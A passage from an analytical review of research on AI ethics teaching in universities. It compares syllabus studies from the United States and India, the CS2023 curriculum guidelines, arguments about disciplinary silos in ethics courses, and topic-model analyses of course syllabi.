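| Source | Crowd-sourced list and leading computer science departments | Google searches |
| Categories | Built from the syllabi | Fixed beforehand |
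| Percentages are shares of | Syllabi | Topics |

The last row rules out most comparisons. Bias was in 87% of the earlier courses, but Hooper doesn't give the number of later courses that covered it, so these papers don't show whether it became more or less common. A shared codebook would not have solved everything, because what counts as "Here and Now" changes over time. In 2019, a coder might have assigned the future of AI category to a class on software that writes students' essays, but Hooper's codebook lists generative AI writing as a present-day topic.

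The small samples are another problem. Even if both studies had sampled randomly and counted in the same way, a topic found in about half the syllabi would have to rise or fall by about 27 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A change from 45% to 60% would be quite important for teaching, but it could not be distinguished from chance in samples this small.

The samples also aren't random, and what researchers find depends heavily on how they search. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, published in 2025, also analyses 24 syllabi. Its researchers asked for syllabi at a conference on using computing to increase access and equity, and searched online for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus". They found 18 graduate and 6 undergraduate courses, whereas Hooper's list has 6 graduate and 18 undergraduate courses. Two-thirds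 of their courses were in computer science departments, while most of Hooper's were outside science and engineering. These collections were published within a year of each other, so a difference between 2019 and 2025 could easily come from how researchers searched.

The environment allows the closest comparison, since both studies reported on it. Garrett and colleagues built their categories from whatever the syllabi contained and named sustainability as a gap, so the omission was in the courses rather than the study. Hooper is therefore unfair to say that they focused only on social effects because they worked before the boom in generative AI.

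The number of standalone courses with environmental content thus went from apparently none of 31 to somewhere between 1 and 9 of 24. If it was four, and the period made no difference, all four would fall in the later group by chance only about 3% of the time. With three or fewer, chance remains a reasonable explanation. A small increase is likely anyway, because the subject now gets much more public attention, but the two studies can't confirm it. The subject wasn't new to ethics teaching. As Hooper notes, Fiesler and her co-authors had already found green computing and geoengineering in some technology ethics courses.

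Technical courses have made no obvious progress in covering ethics. *How AI Ethics is Taught*, the 2026 review of 955 AI-related syllabi, found that most courses with AI ethics content gave it one or two sessions, about the same as in the earlier sample, where it got the last two classes of term. Algorithmic bias and data privacy were again among the common themes. So were transparency and social impact, which may be additions since 2020 or different labels for topics already taught.

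Degree requirements are the clearest sign of growth. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) surveyed US undergraduate programmes in spring 2026 and analysed the required courses of 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors. More than a third of the majors require a course on ethics in AI, as do just under a quarter of the minors. At least 23 majors therefore require every student to take such a course, which gives its content more influence than that of an elective. Students can still complete up to 43 of the majors without one. No earlier count used the same method, so the rate of growth is unknown.

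## Searches of university course lists for ethics in AI teaching

Garrett et al. and Hooper picked their standalone courses for teaching AI ethics, so their collections can't show how much AI teaching leaves ethics out. To measure that, researchers choose the universities first and then go through their courses, so the result is a share of a known total. This method also covers courses whose teachers have no interest in ethics, if their universities publish course documents.

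Three studies have done this for AI teaching:

| | Saltz and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues | *How AI Ethics is Taught* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2019 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Universities | 20 top American computer science programmes | India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions | Top American universities |
| Courses in the base | 186 in AI, machine learning and data science | 3,395 in computing | 955 related to AI |
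| Courses with ethics | 36 | 75 | 83 |
| Share | 19% | 2.2% | 8.7% |

The figures in the last row cannot be used as a ranking, because they are based on different kinds of courses and the researchers had different standards for what counted as ethics.

### Twenty American programmes

Saltz and colleagues took their 20 programmes from the top of the U.S. News and World Report ranking. They checked each course's description or syllabus for a topic such as privacy, fairness or bias.

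The 36 courses with such a topic are 19% of the total, yet later writers nearly always quote 12%. The 36 include courses that were about ethics in the first place, whereas the 12% covers only technical courses. The published figures are enough to work out the split, assuming that every course in the base was either technical or about ethics. If E of the 36 were ethics courses, then 36 − E technical courses had some ethics, out of 186 − E technical courses in all:

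(36 − E) / (186 − E) ≈ 0.12

E must be 15 or 16, which leaves 20 or 21 technical courses with ethics out of about 170. This fits the 20 technical courses that Garrett and colleagues later studied.

The researchers tried to include every relevant course in those 20 programmes, so the small number of courses matters less than it would in a sample. But the result applies only to those programmes, which are among the richest and most selective in the country.

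The 12% could be too high or too low. Garrett and colleagues write that they "erred on the side of inclusivity" when judging whether a course mentioned ethics. In her slides *AI Ethics for All*, coauthor Fiesler describes the test as an explicit mention of "ethics, privacy, etc.", so a course that treated privacy purely as a mathematical problem could count. But the researchers had only brief catalogue descriptions for some courses and may have missed ethics content in them. The 12% is best read as the share of technical courses that advertised some ethics content.

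Saltz and colleagues argued that teachers should build ethics into machine learning courses. According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's summary, their paper offers questions for finding ethical problems in a machine learning project and example lessons that leave the core technical content intact. The course counts give their argument some support. There were at most 16 ethics courses among 20 programmes, so at least four programmes had no such course in their AI and data science teaching. Students in those programmes could have learned ethics only in a technical class or outside the field. Some may have done so, so the low count doesn't prove that machine learning courses need to cover ethics.

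### Computing courses in India

Mittal and colleagues started from the 100 top engineering institutions in India's 2024 national ranking. They collected the AI curriculum from institutions that had a degree in AI, and the curricula for computer science and related degrees, such as information technology, from the rest. If an institution's official website had no syllabi, they looked for the personal pages of staff who specialised in AI.

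Two researchers then went through the 3,395 syllabi as they stood in June 2025. When the title and description didn't mention AI ethics, they searched the learning outcomes for related themes, including algorithmic fairness, privacy, human rights and the safety of intelligent systems. They found AI ethics in 75 courses at 22 universities, 15 public and 7 private.

Of these 75 courses, 45 had one session on AI ethics, 15 had two, and 10 had a week, which the researchers defined as three to five sessions. The other 5 were entirely about AI ethics. These counts are converted from percentages.

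The headline figure of 2.21%, or about one course in 45, is less damning than it seems because it is a share of computing courses in general, presumably including many on subjects such as databases and networks. A student who took 45 courses would match that percentage if one of them had a session on AI ethics.

The 75 syllabi with some AI ethics made up 2% of courses, but they came from 22 universities, a much larger share of institutions. Fewer than half of the 100 institutions had detailed course information on their official websites. If staff pages gave this information for few others, the 22 were at least 45% of those the researchers could examine. Neither percentage measures how many students were taught any AI ethics, because a university may offer it only in an elective. Mittal and colleagues also found one private institution that offered a degree in AI and machine learning but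 had no AI ethics in any of its courses.

They warn that their collection probably over-represents teachers who are comfortable sharing their materials, and they don't claim that it represents AI education as a whole. Their conclusion that AI ethics is marginal in Indian computing degrees still seems right for the courses they could see. The session counts support this conclusion better than the 2.21% does, because they show that even courses with AI ethics mostly gave it an hour or two.

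The next table gives the topics in the 75 courses. The paper reports percentages, from which the approximate counts follow.

| Topic | Share of 75 courses | Courses (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, law and data governance | 42% | 32 |
| Accountability and policies | 32% | 24 |
| Ethical frameworks and moral reasoning | 24% | 18 |
| Human-AI interaction and agency | 24% | 18 |
| Algorithmic bias and fairness | 18% | 14 |
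| AI safety and robustness | 16% | 12 |
| Concerns specific to generative AI | 11% | 8 |
| Social impact and justice | 8% | 6 |

The paper's abstract does not reflect its table well. The abstract lists the recurring topics as algorithmic fairness, privacy and data governance, transparency, and societal impact. In the table, fairness is fifth, with less than half the share of privacy and law, social impact is last, and transparency has no row. The abstract also omits accountability, which is second in the table.

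The low figure for bias is surprising, because bias, fairness and privacy were the most common ethics topics in the American technical courses from before 2020. Part of the reason may be that many well-known teaching cases, such as the software that American courts used to predict reoffending, come from the United States and may seem remote to a class in India. Mittal and colleagues recommend local material on bias by caste and religion, and on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system.

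The coding may also explain some of the difference. The leading category combines privacy with law and data governance, and its description also includes policy-making and international governance, which would fit equally well under accountability. The human-AI interaction category includes interface design, which many teachers wouldn't call ethics. The eight rows total about 132 entries, fewer than two per course, so coding a few borderline sessions differently could change the order of the middle rows.

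Many of the syllabi also gave little detail. More than 90% of the courses listed no ethics reading, and no syllabus documented an assessment specifically on AI ethics. Taken literally, the assessment finding includes the five courses devoted to AI ethics, whose exams were almost certainly on that subject. The syllabi that mentioned assessment named only its form, such as a quiz or an end-of-semester exam. The lack of documented assessment is therefore weak evidence that teachers didn't assess the subject.

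### Why 2.2% and 8.7% do not measure a gap between countries

Parthasarathy, who also worked on the Indian study, wrote *How AI Ethics is Taught* with Wajdi Aljedaani. Its abstract lists almost the same common themes as the Indian study's abstract, in the same order, with algorithmic bias first. That order didn't match the counts in the Indian study, so bias may not have been the most common topic in the American courses.

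The American share is calculated from AI-related courses only, while the Indian share is calculated from computing courses of every kind. So although the American share is about four times the Indian one, American universities are not necessarily four times as likely to teach AI ethics.

Suppose a department offers 40 computing courses, 8 of them on AI, and one of those 8 includes a session on AI ethics. The department would score 2.5% by the Indian method, which counts all computing courses, but 12.5% by the American one, which counts only AI courses.

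A fair comparison would need the number of AI-related courses among the 3,395, which Mittal and colleagues don't report. The result depends heavily on it. Here is what the Indian share would be under three assumptions, if all 75 courses with AI ethics counted as AI-related:

| AI-related share of the 3,395 courses | AI-related courses | Share with AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 340 | 22% |
| 25% | 849 | 9% |
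| 40% | 1,358 | 6% |

If about a quarter of the Indian courses were related to AI, India matches the American 8.7%. A lower proportion would put India ahead, and a higher one would put the United States ahead, though by much less than the raw figures suggest. The true proportion could be lower than a quarter, because most computing degrees contain far more general courses than AI courses, or higher, because the researchers favoured AI degrees where they existed and searched the web pages of AI specialists.

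Comparing the two American studies is also risky, although both used AI-related courses. The reported share fell from 19% in 2019 to 8.7% in 2026, while public concern about AI was growing, but much of the difference comes from the ethics courses in the earlier count. Among technical courses alone, the earlier share was 12%, and the later one can't have been much above 9% even if all 83 courses were technical. Saltz and colleagues could have closed this smaller gap by coding a little more strictly, since leaving out five of their 20 or so technical courses would have lowered their share to about 9%. The later study also covered five times as many courses, probably from universities further down the rankings.

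The low shares seem to be due more to practical barriers than to reluctant teachers. Aljedaani, Parthasarathy and Aljohani (2026), in *Who Teaches AI Ethics?*, surveyed 91 computing instructors in the United States and found that they were strongly inclined to include AI ethics but faced persistent barriers. People who answer a survey on AI ethics are probably keener on it than their colleagues. Still, the barriers that Fiesler lists from other research are mostly practical. Teachers already have too much material to cover, can't always change the curriculum, and doubt that they know enough about ethics to teach it. Some also don't see how ethics relates to their course. Dougherty describes one response, Embedded EthiCS, in which philosophers and computing specialists together design short modules for existing technical courses.

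### What the CS2023 guidelines require

These results can be judged against CS2023, the 2023 edition of the curriculum guidelines published by the ACM and its partners. Its chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out 12 hours of AI teaching for every computer science graduate, including three on "Applications and Societal Impact". An earlier draft gave that topic two hours. According to ACM's *AI Gamma Revision Report* (2023), the committee added the third hour after a reviewer asked for more emphasis on ethics, and also meant it to cover generative models in more depth.

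In the three hours that include ethics, students must also work through a practical application of AI, such as one in medicine, and learn roughly what image generators and large language models do and where they fail. The overview of AI's effects on society has six items: ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy and the use of training data, human autonomy and oversight (including regulation), and sustainability. AI safety isn't listed by name, and human oversight is the closest item. Autonomous weapons appear only in an optional unit on robotics. The four required hours on machine learning also include some ethics, mainly bias in data sets, algorithms and evaluation.

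The chapter outlines a ready-made general AI course of 38 hours, 4 of them on applications and societal impact. Most of the Indian courses fall well short of this. If a session lasts about an hour, 60 of the 75 courses that listed AI ethics gave it two hours or less, and the other 3,320 listed none. But the three-hour requirement applies to the whole degree, so a student could meet it through one session in each of three courses if the sessions covered different topics.

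The guidelines also advise teachers not to confine ethics to a separate class session. Their example is a lesson on decision trees, a simple kind of machine learning model, in which students apply the method to a land use problem and then discuss the social and environmental consequences. That lesson might be listed only as "Decision trees" in the schedule, so in a study of syllabi, a teacher who follows the advice could look like one who ignores ethics. Mittal and colleagues reduced this problem by searching learning outcomes as well as topics, but some syllabi stated no learning outcomes.

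They say their findings "align closely" with CS2023, because the learning outcomes in the 75 courses resemble those in the guidelines. This is generous, because the resemblance is limited to the small minority of courses that included AI ethics at all. They also identify gaps, especially on generative AI, since only 11% of the 75 courses covered its ethical problems. That figure may understate how many students learn about the failings of these systems. A technical lecture on why language models make things up would meet part of the CS2023 requirement, but someone coding syllabi for ethics content could reasonably leave it out.

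The syllabi are an early test of the CS2023 guidelines, which came out in January 2024, less than 18 months before the Indian researchers collected their data. Universities often take longer than that to revise a degree, and following the guidelines is optional.

CS2023 also bears on which courses belong in the base. The full guidelines, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), made society and ethics part of most areas of the degree. Twelve of the 16 other subject areas, from operating systems to computer graphics, have their own unit on it. A reader took a different view in a 1997 letter to an ACM magazine, quoted by Fiesler, which said that "discussing the social and ethical impact of computing is not doing computer science". By the standard of CS2023, it is reasonable to look for ethics in nearly every computing course, but less reasonable to look for AI ethics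 in all of them. An operating systems course can meet the guidelines by discussing other ethical questions, yet Mittal and colleagues would count it as a course without AI ethics.

To check whether graduates receive what CS2023 requires, researchers would have to go through degree programmes one by one, identify the compulsory courses and add up the hours. Weichert and colleagues did study programmes but, as Dougherty points out, they excluded ethics taught inside technical courses. They would therefore count a department that followed the advice to integrate ethics, and so had no separate course, as requiring no ethics. Barkhuff and Zegura's figure of 55% avoids this problem, but it covers computing ethics in general, so a degree could qualify without teaching anything about AI.

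## The argument that AI ethics teaching excludes other disciplines

Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) argued in *You Can't Sit With Us* that AI ethics teaching mostly keeps to one discipline's methods and excludes the rest, which they called "exclusionary pedagogy". They put most of the blame on computer science, though they wrote that the humanities and social sciences exclude it in return. Their case draws on research into computing education, theories about academic disciplines, and a survey of 254 courses from the crowd-sourced list. The survey is fairly good evidence that few courses visibly brought disciplines together, but it doesn't show why.

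### From technical training to "ethical unicorns"

Raji and colleagues argue that computer science students learn to rank technical knowledge above other kinds. They describe three traditions in the field, which treat computing as engineering, as mathematics and as an experimental science, and say that all three put technical skill first. They also cite research on teaching. A 2007 review found that introductory programming textbooks concentrated on correct syntax. A 2005 study of degree requirements at 31 American universities found that usability, the specialism most concerned with people, was the one that departments offered least. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed since those studies.

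In their account, computing teachers in a department with these values, who often feel unqualified to teach ethics, reduce it to a quick overview and favour the parts that suit computational methods. Students then come to think they can handle the social side of technology themselves. Raji and colleagues use the term "ethical unicorn" for an imagined programmer who can build a whole system alone, "with a sprinkle of social awareness on top". Students who believe in this ideal have little reason to work with lawyers or sociologists, and get little practice in doing so.

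Suppose a hospital uses software to predict which patients will miss appointments, and double-books their slots. Poorer patients end up waiting longest. A computer scientist trying to solve the problem alone might adjust the model until its errors fall equally on rich and poor patients. A social scientist might discover that the poorer patients miss appointments because their bus is unreliable. A manager could stop the double-booking.

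Raji and colleagues stress that engineers are often absent when a company makes a harmful decision. One of their examples is the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907. A royal commission blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper and others, but a later study of the organisations involved traced much of the trouble to confused contracts, which teaching Cooper about personal responsibility would not have fixed.

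This account is plausible, but two of its claims have little evidence behind them. The first is that ethics teaching aimed at individuals has not noticeably changed how students later do research or build products. If it had, condensed ethics might be good enough. Raji and colleagues cite two articles from the *Journal of Moral Education*, one of them about community service by ethics students. The articles were published in 1991 and 1994, so neither could have covered the AI ethics courses of the 2010s. The second claim is that people who take these courses come to think of themselves as unicorns, but Raji and colleagues present no survey of students or engineers to support it.

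Even so, the idea has lasted. *The politics of curriculum*, an abstract published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), uses "the myth of the ethical unicorn" to criticise computing degrees that treat ethics as something practitioners apply by themselves. *Abstracted Away* (2026), about AI research communities, still cites the 2021 paper. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) raises the question of whether the people who hold responsible AI jobs come from computer science. If employers fill those jobs largely from law or the social sciences, a computing graduate's overconfidence matters less, because people from other disciplines are also involved.

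### The departments behind the 254 courses

Raji and colleagues read 84 syllabi, though they introduce their evidence as a systematic analysis of "over 100 AI ethics syllabi". Of the 254 courses on the list, at 132 universities, 167 had no syllabus freely available online and 3 had one that wasn't in English. The list covers technology ethics in general, so not all the courses were about AI ethics. A seminar on video games or medical ethics may have no reason to teach computational methods, and the absence of those methods from its syllabus is weak evidence of how people teach AI ethics.

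Department was easier to establish, and the paper gives it for all 254 courses. The grouping in the table is the researchers' own.

| Group | Departments (courses) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Computer science (83), engineering (21), mathematics (7) | 111 | 44% |
| Humanities, social sciences and professions | Information or library science (54), philosophy (31), communications (21), law (9), media studies (7), business (6), science and technology studies (5) | 133 | 52% |
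| Other | History, journalism, medicine and others (6) | 6 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | Departments or institutes spanning several fields (4) | 4 | 2% |

These numbers contradict a claim earlier in the same paper. Raji and colleagues write that most ethics courses go "from computer scientists to computer scientists", citing Fiesler and her co-authors. But that study found that about a third of courses were in computer science, as did Raji and colleagues' own survey. Even with engineering and mathematics added, the share stays below half.

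However, the 52% depends heavily on counting information science with the humanities, as Raji and colleagues do. Information schools commonly employ both programmers and social scientists. Moving the 54 information science courses to the technical side would give it 165 courses, or 65%. Counting them as interdisciplinary would raise that group from 4 courses to 58, or 23%. Whether technical departments dominate, and whether interdisciplinary ones are rare, therefore depends on how information schools are classified.

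Departments could split the courses evenly and still exclude each other, if philosophers teach only philosophy students and engineers teach only engineering students. Javed and colleagues' topic modelling is consistent with this, since it found that content varies with the department. The table therefore weakens the claim that computing has taken over ethics teaching, but the disciplines may still teach it separately.

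### Methodological dogmatism

Raji and colleagues name three mechanisms of exclusion, one of which is methodological dogmatism, where disciplines don't respect each other's ways of reaching a conclusion. A statistician may dismiss interviews as anecdotes, while an anthropologist may object that a fairness score leaves out everything important about the people it describes.

The paper's main evidence is that only one surveyed course explicitly mentioned differences in method between disciplines. That course was also the only one to teach methods from the humanities or social sciences as a supplement to computational thinking. No course listed a discussion of the limits of its own discipline. The paper also reports that "several" computer science courses looked at ethics from a purely computational perspective, and that "a few" consisted mainly of technical projects or problem sets, without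 readings or scheduled discussions. It doesn't give exact numbers for either group.

The criterion behind the count of one may also be too strict. Raji and colleagues report that some humanities and social science courses teach that quantitative fixes are insufficient for certain harms because they require too much abstraction. These courses cover differences of method, even if their syllabi never mention them explicitly. According to the paper's statement of contributions, the first author carried out the empirical analysis. The paper doesn't report a second coder or define what counted as an explicit mention, so another reader of the same 84 syllabi might have counted several courses instead of one.

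A larger problem is that dogmatism is an attitude, which is rarely visible in a schedule of readings. Teachers leave material out for many reasons. *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education* (Zhang, Suresh and Netter, 2025) reports interviews with 14 people who taught ethics in AI courses at three American universities. One said that some colleagues hesitated to use ideas from the humanities and social sciences because they might oversimplify the ideas or lack the time to teach them properly. Their syllabi would look the same as those of teachers who thought the humanities worthless. Some discussions of method may also be missing from a syllabus because they are unplanned, such as when a student asks why the class is reducing fairness to a number.

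It would help to know how often courses in other subjects discuss the limits of their own discipline. If economics or biology syllabi seldom do so either, AI ethics isn't unusually closed. The omission could still be harmful, since AI ethics problems may need several disciplines more than problems in most subjects do.

### Lack of joint outputs

The second mechanism is a lack of joint outputs. The researchers mean that disciplines use different vocabularies, so they struggle to write papers or build things together. Computer scientists and lawyers can both say "fairness" at the same conference and mean incompatible things. (The third mechanism, siloed citations, is that courses assign few works from the other side of the divide.)

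The evidence concerns who can take or teach a class. Raji and colleagues found that five of the 254 courses had cross-disciplinary teaching or prerequisites light enough for students of different subjects to enrol together. Only one explicitly had no prerequisites. Another 35 were compulsory, mostly for students of computing and related subjects, so the students in each class tend to come from one field. The University of California, Berkeley, had separate courses in law, information, computer science and history.

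Five looks like an undercount. The notes that contributors added to the crowd-sourced list in its early days describe at least six entries that seem to qualify:

- Columbia's "Data: Past, Present, and Future" belonged to both history and applied mathematics and had no prerequisites.
- Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Santa Clara University, produced a software ethics module with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.
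- MIT listed "Ethics for Engineers", which combined Aristotle and Hobbes with engineering disasters, in several departments.
- A Guilford College course counted towards degrees in philosophy, cybersecurity and computing.
- Utah sometimes listed its course on ethics in video games under philosophy as well.
- Several Berkeley departments shared a human rights investigations lab.

Contributors may have removed some of these by the time of the survey, or the researchers may have used a stricter test. But even three times their figure would be 15 courses, or 6% of the total, so their conclusion that visibly shared courses were rare would still hold.

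An older source also supports the argument, and doesn't depend on teachers volunteering for a list. *On Teaching Computer Ethics within a Computer Science Department* (Quinn, 2006) reports a 2005 poll of 50 accredited American computer science programmes. In 55% of them, students had to take an ethics course inside the department. Another 15% sent students to an ethics course in another department, typically philosophy, and 30% spread ethics across other computing courses. Only the University of Alabama in Huntsville shared the teaching between departments, and there computer science and philosophy took turns running the course rather than teaching it together.

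Raji and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that departments don't open their ethics courses to outsiders because ABET requires every computing student to take one. ABET has no such requirement, and 30% of the accredited programmes in Quinn's poll had no separate ethics course.

None of this measures joint work, such as co-written papers. Students may never work together even if they shared a classroom, and those from a closed course may still write papers with sociologists later. To test whether shared classes lead to later collaboration, researchers would have to follow graduates of both kinds of course and compare whom they work with.

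### What the theory of disciplines adds

Raji and colleagues draw on theories about how academics classify knowledge to explain the pattern. In 1973 Anthony Biglan reported how 168 university teachers placed 36 disciplines on two scales, from "hard" to "soft" and from "pure" to "applied". In this scheme, computer science is hard and applied, and the humanities are soft and pure. In a related scheme by David Kolb, computing is "abstract" and "active", and the humanities are "concrete" and "reflective".

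Raji and colleagues argue that these labels are judgements of worth presented as descriptions. "Hard" suggests accurate and "soft" suggests vague, while "active" implies that engineers are the ones who get things done. They contrast this with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who sorted knowledge by the interest it serves: controlling things, understanding each other or becoming free from domination. On that view, computing and the humanities serve different purposes and neither ranks above the other. If the ranking comes from a choice of labels, universities could change it.

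The researchers rightly call the link between these labels and economic value a hypothesis. Biglan recorded opinions from half a century ago, and nothing in the 84 syllabi shows that such opinions influenced how anyone designed a course. The categories also fit the survey poorly, because Raji and colleagues describe the humanities and social sciences as "pure" but include business and law, which train people for professions, in their humanities and social science group.

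Quinn's interviews suggest that accreditation is another cause. Several departments had created their own ethics course after struggling to show accreditation evaluators that they taught the subject. Evaluators wanted to see graded student work, which is hard to collect when ethics is spread over many classes. They also wanted students to discuss moral problems specific to computing, which a general philosophy course might barely cover. A department could therefore teach ethics on its own without looking down on philosophers. Both causes could operate together, but changing how academics think about "soft" subjects would have little effect on a department whose main concern is its next accreditation visit.

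### The case for ethics taught by computer scientists

Quinn also defended the arrangement on its merits, fifteen years before the unicorn paper. He was a computer scientist at Oregon State University and had taught a computer ethics course nine times. He first considered the objection that computer science departments let mathematicians teach their students mathematics, so they could also let philosophers teach them ethics. He answered that students later see their computing professors use mathematics every week, but many of those professors are reluctant to raise moral questions. If only philosophers teach ethics, students may never see a computer scientist doing ethics and may conclude that it is for people with a doctorate in philosophy.

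An instructor in Zhang and colleagues' study made a similar point about engineers who build algorithms and leave others to think about how they are used. The instructor said this division of labour "absolves you of the responsibility to think about it". Quinn added that a computing teacher can spend more time on cases from the profession, and that one who has prepared an ethics course is more likely to bring up ethics in other classes. He thought this last effect might be the most important.

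Many computing teachers agree with him. *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 138 computing instructors, nearly all in the United States, and found that 71.5% disagreed that departments such as philosophy or sociology, rather than computing faculty, should teach ethics topics. Two-thirds felt confident that they could include ethics in their own teaching. One respondent wanted ethics in computing classes but wrote of the teachers, "I just worry they'll do it poorly". The recruitment message mentioned ethics, so the sample probably leans towards people who like the subject.

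*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection critical of current practice, is harsher. It describes computing ethics classes taught by people who have picked up some ethics on their own but have little training in it, let alone in the study of race. One AI ethics syllabus it discusses listed robots as an ethical issue but not race. Fiesler and colleagues found that philosophy was the most common degree subject among instructors on the crowd-sourced list, which suggests that those instructors were better prepared. But they volunteered their courses, and an instructor assigned to teach ethics at short notice may be much closer to the collection's description.

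The disagreement with Raji and colleagues is partly about what an ethics course is for. Quinn wanted students to notice moral questions in everyday decisions at work, such as whether to log users' locations, and a computer scientist can probably teach that well. Raji and colleagues wanted students to help solve problems that no engineer can solve alone, such as the double-booking at the hospital.

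The survey answers also conflict less than they appear to. Smith and colleagues asked about outsiders replacing computing faculty. When Barkhuff and colleagues offered a team from several disciplines as an option, most of their respondents chose it. Quinn himself advised computing teachers to get help from philosophers, and about a third of the ethics-teaching respondents in Smith and colleagues' survey named collaboration within their university as their most helpful resource. Smith and colleagues suggest that experts from other departments could teach ethical theory in separate courses, while computing teachers handle the questions closest to their own field. They write that a machine learning teacher needn't read Kant to the class. Raji and colleagues would presumably accept this only if the two groups of teachers also met.

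### The proposed remedy and courses that resemble it

Raji and colleagues want teachers to start from the people whom a system affects and then ask which methods the problem calls for. They make five recommendations:

1. Show students successful work by people from different disciplines, and let them do some themselves, through joint courses with few prerequisites.
2. Begin with real problems, using case studies that make clear what each participant contributed.
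3. Name people other than engineers in the syllabus, including regulators and those whom the technology affects.
4. Bring affected people and community organisers into the classroom.
5. Have students practise judging which discipline's methods suit a problem, and what those methods miss.

One might object that a programmer who has also studied some sociology is exactly the kind of "unicorn" that "You Can't Sit With Us" criticises, a technologist who is supposed to be able to do everything. The paper replies that the aim is for students to recognise and respect other people's methods, so that they know when to ask for help. Students may not take it that way, since a little knowledge of a subject can also make people overconfident.

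They offer climate science as a precedent, citing a study in northern Sweden that combined weather records with interviews of Sami reindeer herders. The study is a good example of interdisciplinary research, but it doesn't show that interdisciplinary teaching produces researchers who can do such work.

A course at Swarthmore College comes close to their first recommendation. A computer scientist and a philosopher designed and taught "Ethics and Technology" together, and students could enrol with an introductory course in either subject. Everyone wrote philosophy papers and completed AI labs. At first, the computing students worried about the papers and the philosophy students worried about the labs. *AI Toolkit* (2025) reports that humanities students found the labs accessible and that computing students stayed engaged but wanted more technical work. This shows at least that the mixture is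 workable, though the evidence consists of selected comments from course evaluations, in a paper promoting the software that the labs used.

Other courses follow the advice only in part. *The World of AI* (2025) describes a first-year course in which humanities and technical staff teach together, but all the students are engineers. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025) describes a machine learning course for liberal arts students that uses ideas from critical theory in its ethics material. The paper calls this "no substitute" for teaching by social scientists and humanists and expresses hope for a jointly taught version, but warns that suitable partners can be hard to find.

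Teachers can also accept the criticism and keep a course technical. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) cites Raji and colleagues on the shortage of qualified teachers. It describes a compulsory course for AI master's students in Amsterdam, built around reproducing research. Its designers didn't want students with a technical background to see ethics as a distraction from the real material. This approach is close to what Raji and colleagues criticise, but a compulsory course wouldn't teach much ethics if its students lost interest.

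Some collaboration was under way before Raji and colleagues' paper appeared. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, in which philosophers and computer scientists design modules together, expected to reach nine courses in autumn 2018. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that each group felt insecure about the other's subject. The technical barrier was much lower than many philosophers expected, though they still needed money and time to learn the background. Raji and colleagues mention the programme only among well-meant efforts that clashed with the habits of computer science. This understates its value, since the programme does much of what they recommend.

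Zhang and colleagues' interviews show how such arrangements can still go wrong. At one university, postdoctoral fellows, mostly philosophers, each taught a single one-hour session in someone else's AI course. Their training made it easier to choose cases, but one of them wanted two sessions and got one. At another, undergraduate teaching assistants, mostly from computer science, ran three to six discussions or assignments a term. They controlled the content and timing but often had no training in ethics, and they found it hard to choose material. Because each arrangement was studied at only one university, other local differences may explain part of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues, citing Raji and colleagues, recommend jointly designed modules and team-taught courses, and they add that teachers from outside computing need real authority over the content. In a syllabus study, the philosophers'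 single hour would count as cross-disciplinary teaching, and it would look much the same whether or not they had that authority.

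## Syllabi analysed by topic models and language models

Raji and colleagues based their argument on 84 syllabi, apparently read by one person. Software can process far more documents. Javed and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and concluded that universities teach AI ethics in disciplinary silos. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which can follow a written codebook much as a human coder does. Both methods still require human judgement, either to interpret the word groups that a topic model finds or to write a language model's instructions and check its answers.

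### How a topic model works

Javed and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words, each with a probability. The topics are called "latent", meaning hidden, because the software has to infer them from the words alone.

Suppose that syllabi contained only four words and two topics:

| Word | Topic A | Topic B |
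|---|---|---|
| moral | 50% | 10% |
| robot | 30% | 10% |
| law | 10% | 40% |
| data | 10% | 40% |

If a syllabus is three-quarters topic A and one-quarter topic B, the chance that any given word in it is "moral" is

0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.40

The same calculation gives 25% for "robot" and 17.5% each for "law" and "data". A 200-word syllabus would therefore contain "moral" about 80 times, "robot" 50 times, and "law" and "data" 35 times each.

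The software works backwards from the word counts, looking for the topics and mixtures that would make the counts in the whole collection likely. Programs like the one Javed and colleagues used begin by assigning every word to a topic at random. They then revise each assignment many times, favouring topics that already account for much of the syllabus the word appears in and already include that word often. Words that keep appearing in the same syllabi end up in the same topic.

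LDA ignores word order, so it counts "this course does not cover robots" as a mention of robots. Its topics can also differ somewhat between runs because it starts from a random state.

In topic modelling, researchers choose the number of topics and name them. Javed and colleagues chose the number with a coherence score, which is higher when a topic's leading words often appear in the same documents. Two experts in AI ethics and teaching then named each topic after looking at its 15 most probable words and the syllabi in which it featured. They might have called topic A "machine ethics" and topic B "data protection".

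### Ten topics in 166 syllabi

Most of the 166 syllabi came from the crowd-sourced list. To find more courses outside the United States, the researchers searched Google and Bing, sometimes through connections that made them appear to be in countries such as Turkey, India and South Africa. Even so, 116 of the courses were in North America, 33 in Europe, 11 in Asia and 6 in Oceania and South America. (The paper's abstract has different figures for Europe and the other regions, which bring the total to 173.)

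LDA produced ten topics. Five were administrative, with leading words such as "grade", "email" and "plagiarism". The other five concerned course content:

| Topic | Some of its leading words |
|---|---|
| Media & society | society, digital, internet, algorithm, culture, platform |
| Philosophy | philosophy, human, moral, machine, future, robot |
| Responsibility | decision, people, principle, build, responsibility, law |
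| Data security | data, legal, law, security, algorithm, bias |
| Applications | ai, application, video, search, develop, story, table |

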